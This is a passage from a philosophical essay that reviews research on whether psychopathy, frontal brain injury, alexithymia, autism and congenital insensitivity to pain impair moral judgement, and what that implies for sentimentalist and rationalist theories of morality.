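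Philosophers find psychopathy useful because it seems to separate feeling from understanding. Researchers generally think psychopathic people can work out what others believe and want. *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* (Yoder, Harenski and colleagues, 2015) notes, however, that this finding hasn't always held up. Psychopathic people respond less to distress. In 1997, R. J. R. Blair and colleagues showed pictures to psychopathic and other men and measured their skin's electrical conductance, which rises when people are aroused. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to crying faces, but just as much to pictures such as an angry face or a shark's mouth. If psychopathic people also judge moral matters badly, their weak response to distress is an obvious possible cause.

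Jurjako, Malatesti and McMillan (2018) single out Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised from the various measures of psychopathy. An assessor interviews the person, reads his records, and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, for a maximum of 40. Researchers often require a score of at least 30 to call someone a psychopath, though some European studies use a lower threshold. Only four items are in the checklist's affective group, which covers traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, so someone could score 32 without a point on any of the four. This is unlikely because the traits tend to occur together, but a high score does not directly measure how little a person feels.

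### Talking in class and pulling hair

The best-known evidence that psychopathic people judge badly comes from a test that psychologists devised for children. Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that children as young as three will say it is all right to talk in class if the teacher allows it, but not to hit someone or pull their hair, whatever the teacher says. They distinguish moral offences from conventional ones, which depend on an authority's rules.

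In 1995 Blair gave this test to patients in psychiatric hospitals with the legal classification "psychopathic disorder", and compared those who scored high on Hare's checklist with those who didn't. He concluded that psychopaths were significantly more likely to fail to distinguish moral from conventional wrongs, and attributed this to their lack of empathy. On this view, someone who doesn't share the victim's pain fails to see it as a reason against hitting that still holds when a teacher allows it.

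If this explanation were right, the psychopathic patients would have missed the special reason against hitting, and should have said that hitting was fine once the teacher allowed it. Instead, Levy reports, they tended to say that *nothing* on the list was acceptable, whoever permitted it. Blair suggested that they were trying to show that they had reformed, and called every offence serious because they couldn't tell which ones were. But a patient who could tell might also condemn everything if he thought it would impress the staff. The other patients had the same incentive and still drew the distinction, which supports Blair's suggestion unless psychopathic patients try harder to make an impression.

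Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the test so that calling every offence moral would not help. They asked 109 imprisoned offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison, to pick a set number of acts as moral offences. On a list of eight moral and eight conventional offences, for example, a man who calls all sixteen moral gets eight right whether or not he knows the difference. If he must pick exactly eight, he will get all sixteen right if he knows the difference and about eight if he is guessing.

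In this version, an offender's total psychopathy score did not predict his performance, but his IQ did, and so did some of the narrower groups of traits within psychopathy. The three researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong, which is a more cautious claim than saying that they judge normally. The total score counts impulsiveness and criminal history as well as coldness, so coldness could affect judgement even if the total score does not predict it.

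In the new version, the offenders also answered a slightly different question. According to *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* (2018), they had to pick out the acts that members of society rate as morally wrong. An offender could correctly pick out hitting while thinking that society is mistaken about it, or without caring whether society is right.

These results weaken Hutton's premise, taken from Werner, that people without emotional empathy need rules to judge an act wrong regardless of authority. Blair's patients judged too many acts wrong regardless of authority. When Aharoni and his colleagues removed the reward for doing so, the link with total psychopathy score disappeared.

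One result in Blair's study fits the premise better. He asked the patients why the acts were wrong, and the psychopathic ones mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the others. They may have been condemning hitting because there is a rule against it. Werner's claim allows for this, so it is hard to test with hitting, since every adult knows that rule. No one asked the patients to give up a moral theory they believed in, as Fred did. Barney could understand the difference between hitting and talking in class, as they did, and still never question his principles.

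### Dilemmas

Hitting a classmate is an easy case, so other researchers have used sacrificial dilemmas like Switch and Footbridge. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, 23 other offenders from the same hospital and 35 healthy men. Fourteen of the dilemmas involved harming someone up close, as in Footbridge, and seven involved harm at a distance, as in Switch. The men had also taken a stress test, which significantly raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders.

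All three groups were more willing to accept harm at a distance than harm up close, and the groups did not differ significantly. They also gave similar answers when asked how important it is to keep promises or not to steal. Cima and her colleagues concluded that psychopathic people know what is right and wrong but don't care.

With only 14 psychopathic men, the study could easily have missed a difference. In eight of the 11 close-up dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopathic men's average approval was higher than the healthy men's. In four, it was 20 to 40 per cent higher than both other groups', though answers varied so much within each group that this could be chance. Also, the men answered "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it right?", so the dilemmas measured what they said they would do more directly than what they thought permissible.

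People's answers may depend on whether they are asked if an act is acceptable or if they would do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) asked 102 students both questions. Students with more psychopathic traits, especially emotional ones, were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone for the greater good, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This supports Cima's conclusion that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. It also makes it more puzzling that the psychopathic men in her study gave ordinary answers when asked what they would do.

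Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some studies used moral dilemmas, and others used tests based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. These tests ask people to rank reasons, such as those for and against stealing a drug to save one's wife. People who rank general principles above self-interest score higher. The average correlation between psychopathy and unusual answers was .16 for the dilemmas and .10 for the tests of reasoning, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

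A correlation of .16 is small. Suppose 100 people high in psychopathy and 100 people low in it answer a dilemma. The correlation would be .16 if 58 of the first group and 42 of the second gave unusual answers. At the usual statistical threshold, a study of 109 people would fail to detect a relation of this size about six times in ten. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore be due to chance. But Marshall and her colleagues did not include the moral/conventional task, so we can't use their average to decide whether Blair or Aharoni was right.

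The psychopathy score may also hide differences between its parts. *Rational, emotional, or both?* (2021) reports that the four groups of traits on Hare's checklist relate in contrasting ways to people's answers to dilemmas. Two samples with the same average score could therefore give different results if one contains more cold offenders and the other more impulsive ones.

Unusual answers to dilemmas are not necessarily wrong. Marshall and her colleagues counted utilitarian answers, which accept harming one person to save more, as unusual, so a utilitarian would have to conclude from their results that psychopathic people are slightly *better* judges. In *The mismeasure of morals* (2011), Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found that people who endorsed more utilitarian solutions scored higher for psychopathy and for Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others. They doubted whether such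 answers were a good measure of moral judgement. A callous person can still be right about a case, though he may have reached the answer without caring about the people he would save.

A newer method separates these possibilities. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews research with the CNI model, which uses several versions of each dilemma. The versions differ in whether the benefits of acting outweigh the harms and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act. Researchers use the pattern of answers to estimate three probabilities. C is the probability that the consequences decide the answer. N is the probability that the norm decides it when the consequences don't. I is the probability that the person chooses not to act when neither the consequences nor the norm decides the answer.

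The most common finding is that people high in psychopathy are less sensitive to moral norms (N). For example, *Do High Psychopaths Care More about Moral Consequences than Low Psychopaths* (2020) tested 869 people in China and found that high scorers were less sensitive to norms but did not differ in sensitivity to consequences (C) or general preference for inaction (I). High scorers gave somewhat more utilitarian answers on the traditional measure because they gave less weight to norms, not because they gave more weight to saving lives.

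Weak sensitivity to norms can lead to mistakes that both sides of the trolley debate would recognise, such as accepting an act that a norm forbids and that would also do more harm than good. If C is 0.2 and I is 0.5, someone with an N of 0.6 will accept such an act in 16 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5). With an N of 0.4, the figure is 24 per cent. I chose these numbers only to illustrate the model, and real differences may be smaller.

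The review also describes a study that tested whether people high in psychopathy misunderstand society's standards or merely reject them. American participants said either whether they found an act acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that both explanations are partly true. An earlier study, *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders* (Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl, 2011), asked 222 male offenders about their own values and found that those with more psychopathic traits were less concerned about preventing harm and about fairness. Offenders who give harm and fairness less weight may still be able to say what society would condemn.

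### Fear and accidents

If a weak response to others' distress affects moral judgement, the effect should be largest for acts that are wrong because of the distress they cause. Breaking someone's arm is wrong partly because it causes an injury, which anyone can see. A threat may cause no injury, so understanding why it is wrong requires appreciating how bad it is to be afraid.

Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, tested this idea in three studies. In the first, 40 students and other volunteers rated how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, such as "You better watch your back". People with more psychopathic traits found the frightening remarks more acceptable, with a correlation of .35. Psychopathic traits were not significantly correlated with answers to a separate questionnaire about the importance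 of not harming people (−.13).

With 40 people, the true correlation for frightening remarks could plausibly be anywhere from about .04 to .60. The two questionnaires also differed in more than subject, since one covered particular remarks and the other general values. For their second study, Cardinale and Marsh therefore wrote eight stories, each with four versions in which the victim suffered physical harm, fear, both or neither. Across the studies, they found that psychopathy affected judgements about causing fear but made little difference to judgements about physical harm. In the third study, people's judgements about fear also predicted how much they used aggression to get what they wanted.

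The first study suggests how the mistake comes about. The volunteers also said how they would feel if someone made each remark to them. Those with more psychopathic traits were less likely to say that the threats would frighten them, and this statistically accounted for part of the link between their traits and their verdicts. Cardinale and Marsh mention an imprisoned sex offender who said that he knew his victims were frightened but didn't really understand it, because he had been frightened himself and hadn't found it unpleasant. He had presumably heard many times that fear is terrible, so being told this by other people may not be enough for an unfeeling judge to understand how bad fear is.

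The evidence on accidental harm is less clear. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) asked 20 psychopathic and 25 other offenders to judge deliberate, attempted and accidental harm. The groups differed only on accidental harm, which the psychopathic offenders considered more permissible. Young and her colleagues suggest that these offenders failed to appreciate what the victim went through. But if a host served a guest a dish that made her dangerously ill, and he had no way of knowing about her allergy, many people would say on reflection that he did nothing wrong, and that their first impulse to blame him came from horror at what happened to her. A judge who feels less horror may get this case right more easily. If the guest had mentioned her allergy and the host forgot, the same judge might excuse him too quickly.

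In all these studies, researchers tell people what to judge, so the results can't show whether a psychopathic person would notice a wrong that nobody had pointed out. Yoder and his colleagues came closer to testing this. They scanned the brains of 88 imprisoned men while showing them short scenes of one person harming or helping another. For half of the session the men said whether each scene took place indoors, and for the other half they said whether the action was wrong. The 28 men who scored at least 30 on Hare's checklist answered both questions as accurately as the 32 who scored below 20. But the two groups' brain activity differed, even when the question was about location.

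Yoder and his colleagues take this as evidence that psychopathy disrupts the network of brain areas that directs attention to important things. If so, a psychopathic man might recognise cruelty when asked about it but fail to notice it otherwise. The scans are weak evidence for this, because nobody tested what the men noticed. Sackris also points out that brain studies of psychopathy often contradict one another. One analysis of many such studies found reduced activity in the amygdala, an area involved in fear, but a later analysis that included most of the same studies did not.

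### Rationalist replies

Shaun Nichols argued in *How Psychopaths Threaten Moral Rationalism* (2002) that rationalists can't explain Blair's result. If people draw the moral/conventional distinction by reason, psychopathic people should be able to draw it, since they can reason and take other people's points of view. Nichols concluded that ordinary people combine rules against causing harm with an emotional response to harm, and that psychopathic people lack this response.

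Heidi Maibom answered in *Moral Unreason* (2005) that psychopathic people's reasoning is impaired too. They often attend too narrowly to what they are doing, abandon their plans, and in experiments keep making a response after it has begun to harm them. A Kantian would expect such people to judge badly. To test a maxim, they have to ask whether they could pursue their own ends if everybody acted on it, and they can't do this well if they have trouble keeping track of ends and means.

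Joshua May considers both kinds of evidence in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). He argues that psychopathic people's moral judgement is less impaired than Nichols assumed, and that problems with attention and learning could explain the impairment they do have. The later experiments support his first claim. The second is harder to establish, because when people have little empathy or guilt and also reason poorly, we can't tell which defect causes the impairment. The results about fear are hard to explain by poor reasoning alone, since poor reasoning should also affect judgements about physical harm.

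Poor reasoning could also explain psychopathic people's mistakes, so it is hard to attribute them to lack of feeling. Their successes are easier to interpret. If someone with little empathy and poor concentration can still tell moral from conventional offences, someone with equally little empathy but good concentration should find it at least as easy.

Sackris objects more generally to the idea of moral colour-blindness. He argues that people use the same ability to judge moral and other matters, so no disorder could disable moral judgement alone. But colour-blind people's general ability to judge is also intact. They misjudge traffic lights because their eyes give them too little information. Similarly, a psychopathic person might have an intact general ability and still misjudge threats because he lacks information about how bad fear is.

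Sentimentalists can also explain the successes. *Emotion as the Categorical Basis for Moral Thought* mentions the reply that psychopathic people's verdicts are only "inverted commas" judgements, because people who sincerely think an act is wrong have some motivation to avoid it. Nichols himself gives a reason to doubt this. He asked students about a psychopath who says that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care, and most thought the psychopath really did understand that it was wrong.

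The other reply is that psychopathic people may still have enough emotion to make moral judgements. Cardinale and Marsh note that psychopathic people find pain unpleasant, and Cima and her colleagues accept that the 14 men they studied may have kept enough emotion of the right kind. Psychopathic people may also still feel anger, which Prinz gives a larger role in moral judgement than empathy. So the experiments are evidence against the claim that moral judgement requires normal empathy or guilt, but they can't refute the claim that it requires some affective response.

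Most of the people tested with Hare's checklist were in prison or a secure hospital. People with similar traits who have stayed out of trouble may judge better, perhaps because they learn more easily from punishment. The students and volunteers in other studies mostly had milder traits, so their results are weaker evidence of how someone with almost no empathy would judge.

Psychopathic people also grow up hearing the moral judgements of people who do feel empathy and guilt. Cardinale and Marsh suggest that someone could condemn pushing a man off a footbridge just by knowing that people forbid deliberate physical harm. This might explain their own results. Parents tell children not to hit far more often than they tell them not to frighten people, so someone who relied on this teaching would have less guidance when judging a threat.

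An experiment could separate this explanation from one that concerns fear in particular. It would ask people high in psychopathy to judge both frightening acts that people have clear rules against, such as pointing an unloaded gun at someone as a joke, and physical harms too unusual to be covered by any rule. If they judged the frightening acts correctly but misjudged the unusual harms, their difficulty would be with cases that nobody had taught them. If they excused the frightening acts but condemned the unusual harms, their difficulty would be with fear.

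## Brain injury, alexithymia, autism and insensitivity to pain

Psychopathic people have usually been callous since childhood. When one of them misjudges a threat, it is hard to tell whether he needed emotion to make that judgment or to learn right from wrong years earlier. An adult who loses part of his emotional life to a tumour or a burst blood vessel is easier to interpret, because he learned right from wrong with ordinary feelings. If he still judges well afterwards, that counts against the operational claim but not against the developmental claim.

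### Injury in adulthood

Researchers have mostly studied injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. This region lies at the front of the brain, just above the eye sockets, and extends up the inner surfaces where the two halves face each other. It sends signals to the areas that produce the bodily side of emotion, such as sweating. According to *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, adults with damage there usually score normally on tests of language, memory and general intelligence. But they become self-centred, behave inappropriately, make poor decisions, and feel little emotion, apart from outbursts often caused by frustration.

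The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues made one such patient, EVR, famous. He was a successful accountant with a family until his mid-thirties, when surgeons removed a large tumour pressing on both frontal lobes. He remained highly intelligent but lost one job after another, went bankrupt in a business with a disreputable partner, and divorced twice. Choosing a restaurant could take him hours, because he compared the menu, seating and management of each.

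Jeffrey Saver and Damasio (1991) tested whether EVR had lost his knowledge of how people ought to behave. They described social problems to him, asked for possible solutions and likely consequences, and gave him Kohlberg-style moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who had much the same history. After producing a long list of sensible options, Elliot remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

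EVR could judge problems that were described to him. His disastrous life isn't evidence against this, because most of his failures were failures of prudence. But the testers had already picked out the facts that mattered, so the tests didn't measure whether he would have noticed a friend's humiliation on his own.

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested whether such damage changes moral verdicts themselves. They compared six patients who had damage to this region on both sides of the brain with 12 patients who had damage in areas unimportant for emotion and 12 healthy people. Relatives' reports and interviews indicated that five of the six had severely reduced empathy, guilt and embarrassment, while the sixth was less badly affected. None of the six sweated normally when shown upsetting pictures.

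Everyone answered questions about 50 invented situations. Eighteen had nothing to do with morality, 11 were "impersonal" dilemmas like Switch, and 21 were "personal" ones like Footbridge. The groups did not differ significantly on the first two kinds, but on the personal dilemmas, the patients' odds of accepting the harmful act were 2.81 times those of the healthy people.

The whole difference came from the 13 of the 21 personal dilemmas on which ordinary people disagreed and took longer to answer. In one, the choice is whether to smother a baby whose crying would give away a group of people in hiding. Across the 13, the patients' odds of accepting the act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.38 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If healthy people accepted such an act 40 per cent of the time, the patients would accept it about 76 per cent of the time. The other eight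 personal dilemmas included abandoning a baby to avoid the trouble of looking after it, and every patient rejected the act in all eight.

Healthy raters found the eight easy cases about as emotive as the 13 hard ones, so the patients did not misjudge emotive cases in general. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on two norms they still knew, one against harming people and one for maximising total welfare. Only the first applies to abandoning a baby for convenience, but the two conflict over smothering a baby to save a group. This explains why the patients had no trouble with the easy cases, but not why they tended to follow the welfare norm when the two conflicted.

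The psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory fills that gap by proposing that an emotional reaction makes people reject harming someone directly, while slower reasoning about costs and benefits favours saving more lives. On this account, weakening the reaction leaves the reasoning unopposed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* reports an objection to interpreting the six patients this way: their damage also included an area that, according to the theory, is responsible for the reasoning.

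Another theory holds that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines emotional signals with estimates of benefit into an overall verdict. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, object that, if so, damage to the region should leave the raw aversion in control and make patients *less* willing to push the man. They propose that the region first produces the aversion, by comparing the act with a principle such as "do not kill", and then revises it in light of the circumstances. If they are right, the aversion depends on a moral principle the person already has and gives that principle force in the decision.

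Moretto, Làdavas and colleagues (2010), in *A psychophysiological investigation of moral judgment after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, measured people's skin conductance while they considered moral dilemmas. Healthy people showed a skin conductance response before they accepted a personal harm, and those with stronger responses accepted such harms less often. Patients with ventromedial prefrontal damage accepted more of them and showed no response beforehand. These results tie moral verdicts to bodily arousal more closely than Koenigs and colleagues could. But healthy people who accepted the harm were aroused too, so arousal didn't determine their answer. The arousal may also have come from a judgement already under way that pushing a man to his death is terrible.

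These patients are not a pure case of missing emotion either. They reject unfair take-it-or-leave-it offers of money more often than other people do, apparently out of anger. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) also list problems with imagining the future, thinking about what might have been, and recognising emotion, any of which could change a verdict on a dilemma. Damage to the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, changes verdicts in the opposite direction. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* compared patients with healthy people, 16 participants in all, and found that the patients accepted personal harm less often in the hard cases.

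### Whether a changed verdict is a mistake

Even if reduced emotion did make the six patients more willing to smother the baby, it doesn't follow that they became worse judges. Heinzelmann, Ugazio and Tobler point out in *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* (2012) that consequentialists can accept killing one person to save several, but Kant's ban on using people merely as means rules it out. Caltech used the headline *Certain Types of Brain Damage Can Improve Utilitarian Moral Judgments, Research Shows*, but could equally have written that brain damage makes people worse at respecting rights.

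These dilemmas can settle little about which group judges more reliably, because the scores depend entirely on which moral theory the marker favours. Suppose accepting the harm is always right if utilitarianism is true and always wrong if Kant is right. At the rates imagined above, the patients get 76 per cent right on the first theory and 24 per cent on the second, while healthy people get 40 and 60 per cent. Someone exactly undecided between the theories should expect both groups to get half of the answers right. Someone 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism should expect the patients to score about 60 per cent and the healthy people 46.

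Some utilitarians, such as Peter Singer, think healthy people are the ones in error. He argues that our horror at pushing a man off a bridge is left over from a time when people could only hurt each other at close range, and that we should not trust it. A Kantian can answer that the horror is how most people recognise that they would be using the man. Each side can explain the horror in its own terms, so finding its cause in the brain supports neither view.

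Cases where nearly all theories agree are more useful. On the eight easy personal cases, the patients gave the same answer as nearly everybody else, so they kept much of their ordinary moral judgement while having little guilt or empathy.

Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did much worse on another sort of case. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) tested nine patients with this damage, seven with damage elsewhere and eight healthy people. Participants read stories in which, for example, a woman puts powder in a friend's coffee. In some versions she believes the powder is sugar and in others she believes it is poison, and her belief may be true or false. Participants rated her action from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

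The patients rated failed attempts to harm as more permissible than the other two groups did, but their ratings of accidents, successful attempts and innocent acts did not differ significantly. All nine thought it more permissible to try to poison a friend and fail than to poison her by accident. These stories also avoid a weakness of the dilemmas, which asked people "Would you do it?", because they had the patients judge what somebody else had done.

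The patients gave the failed poisoner's intention too little weight by the standard of almost any theory that doesn't judge acts only by their actual results. Utilitarians who judge by likely results, for example, would condemn the attempt because poison usually kills. A theory that judges only by actual results doesn't fully support the patients either. The poisoner only sweetened a cup of coffee, so on that theory her act should be as permissible as innocently adding sugar. The patients rated it worse than that, so they did take her intention into account.

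Young and colleagues suggest that the patients can still react emotionally to harm that actually happens but not to harm they have to infer, such as someone's intention, though they did not measure emotion during the task. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such studies, suggests more broadly that these patients fail to consider anything removed from what they are currently perceiving. Either way, a patient with decades of moral education didn't apply the principle that trying to kill someone is very wrong even if you fail. Most people could state this principle, but knowing it was evidently not enough for him to give it the right weight.

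### Injury in early life

When the damage happens in infancy, the person has to learn morality without a working ventromedial region. Neurologists at the University of Iowa described two of these rare cases in 1999. One was a 20-year-old woman who was run over by a vehicle when she was 15 months old. The other was a 23-year-old man who had a brain tumour removed when he was three months old.

Both young adults had normal intelligence and grew up in stable homes with well-behaved siblings, but they lied often, stole and attacked people, and neither showed guilt or much empathy. The neurologists had also studied more than 25 people whose prefrontal damage occurred in adulthood, and those people generally did not steal or commit violence. Unlike EVR, the two young adults did badly even when a problem was only described to them. They reasoned about moral dilemmas mainly in terms of avoiding punishment,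 as a child of about ten does, and thought of few ways to resolve a conflict with another person. *The Comportmental Learning Disabilities of Early Frontal Lobe Damage* (Price, Daffner and colleagues, 1990) describes two other adults with early damage to both frontal lobes, whose moral development had also stopped at an immature stage.

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, tested the same contrast with 50 situations like those that Koenigs and colleagues had used. In some, a person could gain a selfish benefit by breaking a moral rule, for example by harming an annoying boss. People with ventromedial damage from childhood or adolescence accepted more of these acts than any comparison group. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral competency* (2014) reports that those injured before the age of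 five accepted the most, followed by those injured between eight and 17. People injured as adults rarely accepted them, much like healthy people.

This is good evidence that an intact region matters more for acquiring moral judgement than for keeping it. A person who has learned not to hurt his boss for fun can lose much of his capacity for guilt at 40 and still reject the idea. The developmental claim predicts this pattern, but the operational claim does not, at least for simple cases.

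It is harder to say what the early patients lacked. Both Iowa patients also failed puzzles that required planning several moves ahead but involved no moral feeling. In a card game, they kept choosing the decks that paid well at once and lost money later, and they never developed the faint sweating that healthy players show before a risky choice. They did sweat normally at a sudden loud noise, so they could react to something unpleasant but didn't learn to anticipate it. A child who can't learn from being scolded will miss many moral lessons, regardless of how she feels about the child whose toy she took.

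People whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in adulthood also have difficulty learning from what happens to others. *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others* compared 28 adults with ventromedial damage, 21 people with damage elsewhere and 124 healthy people. Participants learned by trial and error which choices won rewards, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. Those with ventromedial damage were worse at learning to reward the other person. If this kind of learning requires the region, early injury would prevent much of moral education, though someone who could learn in another way might not need the region.

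The early patients in the later study mostly accepted acts such as lying to protect others from injury, which suggests that they gave some weight to other people's welfare. They made mistakes when it conflicted with their own interests. Everyone in these studies had wants of their own from infancy, and perhaps needed guilt and empathy to restrain those wants. The results are therefore weaker evidence about how an agent with no feelings and few interests of its own would learn.

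### Alexithymia

Some people have emotions but find it hard to identify them. Psychologists call this alexithymia and usually measure it with a questionnaire called the 20-item Toronto Alexithymia Scale. One item is about whether people know, when they are upset, if they are sad, frightened or angry. People who say they don't know still get upset, so studying them is a more direct test of whether a good moral judge has to recognise her feelings than of whether she has to have them.

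For *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, Patil and Silani (2014) recruited 331 Italian speakers online, with an average age of 24. The participants filled in the Toronto scale and a questionnaire about empathy. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how appropriate it would be to push the man in Footbridge, and how appropriate to divert toxic fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. The average ratings were 2.51 for pushing the man and 4.56 for diverting the fumes.

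Each extra point on the alexithymia scale was associated with about 2.5 per cent higher odds of rating pushing the man more favourably. Someone 20 points above average, who would clearly count as alexithymic, would have about 1.6 times the odds of an average person. For diverting the fumes, the increase was 1.7 per cent a point, which just missed statistical significance. The two figures are close, so the experiment gives little reason to think that the cases differ, although Patil and Silani had expected alexithymia to affect only Footbridge because diverting fumes is less upsetting.

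Patil and Silani then looked for what links alexithymia to moral judgment. People with higher alexithymia scores reported less empathic concern, or warmth and compassion for people in trouble. People with less empathic concern found pushing the man more appropriate, with the odds changing by about 6.5 per cent for each point. Other parts of empathy, such as taking another person's point of view, made no significant difference. They concluded that alexithymia makes people more utilitarian partly by reducing their concern for the victim.

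The link between alexithymia and approval that runs through empathic concern is very weak. When alexithymia rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, approval rises by about 0.015 of a standard deviation through this link. The range of plausible values only just excludes zero. Patil and Silani also measured everything at the same time, so they had to assume the order of cause and effect. And they relied on people's reports of their own compassion, although the people who most interested them are bad at reporting what they feel.

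High scorers also reported *more* personal distress, the panicky discomfort that some people feel when others are in trouble, so a lack of distress can't explain why they approved of pushing the man. Patil and Silani mention another possible explanation: people who are confused by strong emotions may habitually suppress them. Someone who does this might feel horrified for an instant and then reason as if they didn't.

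### Autism

Autistic people report fear, joy, grief and affection, and many describe their feelings as overwhelming. Philosophers have often mistakenly used them as examples of agents without empathy, and sometimes of agents without much emotion. Many autistic people do find it hard to work out what other people think and feel from hints and expressions. But non-autistic people are often bad at reading autistic people too, as the sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012.

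Alexithymia explains part of the confusion about autism. Kinnaird, Stewart and Tchanturia (2019) combined earlier studies and estimated that about half of autistic people have alexithymia, compared with about one in 20 other people. Patil, Silani and their colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to autistic adults and found that alexithymic traits were associated with more willingness to sacrifice one person to save others, while autistic traits were associated with less.

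Blair (1996) gave autistic children the same kind of moral/conventional task he had given psychopathic patients. The children distinguished acts that hurt someone from acts that only broke a rule, even if they failed simple tests of whether they understood that another person can have a false belief. He later found that autistic children's skin conductance rose when they saw pictures of people in distress, as other children's did. Blair took the two results to support his view that the distinction depends on a basic reaction to distress rather than on the ability to infer what others think.

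Jeanette Kennett argued in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002) that moral agency does not require empathy of the sort Hume described. If psychopathic people lack moral concern because they lack empathy, she reasoned, autistic people should lack moral concern too. Yet many autistic people are conscientious, and are distressed to find that they have hurt somebody. They often have to work out explicitly what others would pick up by sympathy, and they do it because they think that other people's interests give them reasons to act. Kennett concluded that moral agency depends on this concern to do what there is reason to do, as Kant thought.

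The visitor who joked about the smell might be such a person. He doesn't notice the late laugh or the sheet. When the friend tells him afterwards, he is mortified, apologises, and resolves not to joke about anyone's body in hospital again. Once he knows about the humiliation, he needs no help to see that the joke was unkind. He may also follow his new rule when a joke would be welcome.

Victoria McGeer replied in *Varieties of Moral Agency* (2008) that Kennett had shown only that one kind of feeling is missing. Many autistic people have a strong need for order, and become very upset when people break rules or treat similar cases differently. McGeer thinks this need for order is emotional too. On her account, human moral agency draws on compassion for others, concern about one's place in society, and concern for order in the world as a whole. Autistic people may depend more heavily on the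 last.

McGeer seems right that autism can't show what reason would do without feeling, and Blair's skin conductance results support her. If autistic children respond to others' distress, they may have the kind of feeling that Kennett's argument assumed they lacked. But McGeer's account mostly explains why people care about consistency. A person who hates inconsistency will check whether he judges his friends as he judges strangers, and this will improve his judgement if he does it well. Anything else that made him check as regularly would improve it as much. So Kennett can still claim that explicit reasoning can do some of what sympathy does, although her examples don't show that the reasoning can start or continue without any feeling.

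Joseph Moran, Liane Young and their colleagues (2011) gave autistic adults stories like the one about the coffee. The autistic adults judged accidental harm more harshly than other people did, although they passed a standard test of understanding false beliefs. The results from this group and the two others who judged attempts and accidents make it hard to believe that reduced or unusual emotion has one typical effect.

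| Group | Failed attempt to harm | Accidental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with ventromedial damage | More lenient than others | Like others |
| Psychopathic offenders | Like others | More lenient than others |
| Autistic adults | Like others | Harsher than others |

The autistic adults' answers probably have more to do with difficulty in using what another person believed than with any lack of feeling. When a woman poisons a friend by accident, anyone judging her has to weigh her innocent belief against the terrible result. Someone who finds this hard will tend to blame her, and feeling more horror at the poisoning would, if anything, make their judgment worse.

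### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, may burn themselves or break a bone without feeling pain. They have ordinary emotions, so they are not examples of agents without emotions. But studying them can test Zagzebski's idea that people can't understand some things without having felt them. Her example was pity.

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested 12 people who had never felt pain and a comparison group. The two groups gave similar answers when they heard descriptions of painful situations and were asked how much each would hurt, and they were similar at judging pain from people's faces. But when they watched video clips of painful accidents in which nobody's face or voice showed any pain, the people who had never felt pain gave lower and more variable pain ratings and were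 less upset by the clips.

The people with insensitivity to pain had presumably learned from others which injuries hurt, and could use this knowledge when someone described an injury. They could also judge pain from a person's face. They had the most trouble when they saw an injury without a description or a reaction. This isn't direct evidence about moral judgement, because judging how much an act hurts is only part of judging whether it is wrong. But someone who underestimates the pain an act causes will also tend to underestimate how wrong it is.

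The 12 people varied a good deal. Those who scored higher for emotional empathy judged that others were in more pain, both from faces and from the clips. Empathy made no such difference in the comparison group. It seems that people can estimate pain from their own experience of it, and that those without the experience can partly compensate by being strongly affected by other people. An observer with neither the experience nor this emotional response would resemble the least empathic of the 12. He could still learn that a crushed finger is agony, and he would recognise a scream. He would be most likely to misjudge an unfamiliar injury to someone who was keeping quiet about it.

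## Experiments that raise or lower emotion

People with brain injuries, psychopathy or alexithymia differ from other people in more than their emotions, so their unusual verdicts may have other causes. Experimenters can avoid this problem by changing how a randomly chosen half of a group of ordinary people feel before everyone answers the same moral questions. If emotion produces moral judgement, the two halves should answer differently.

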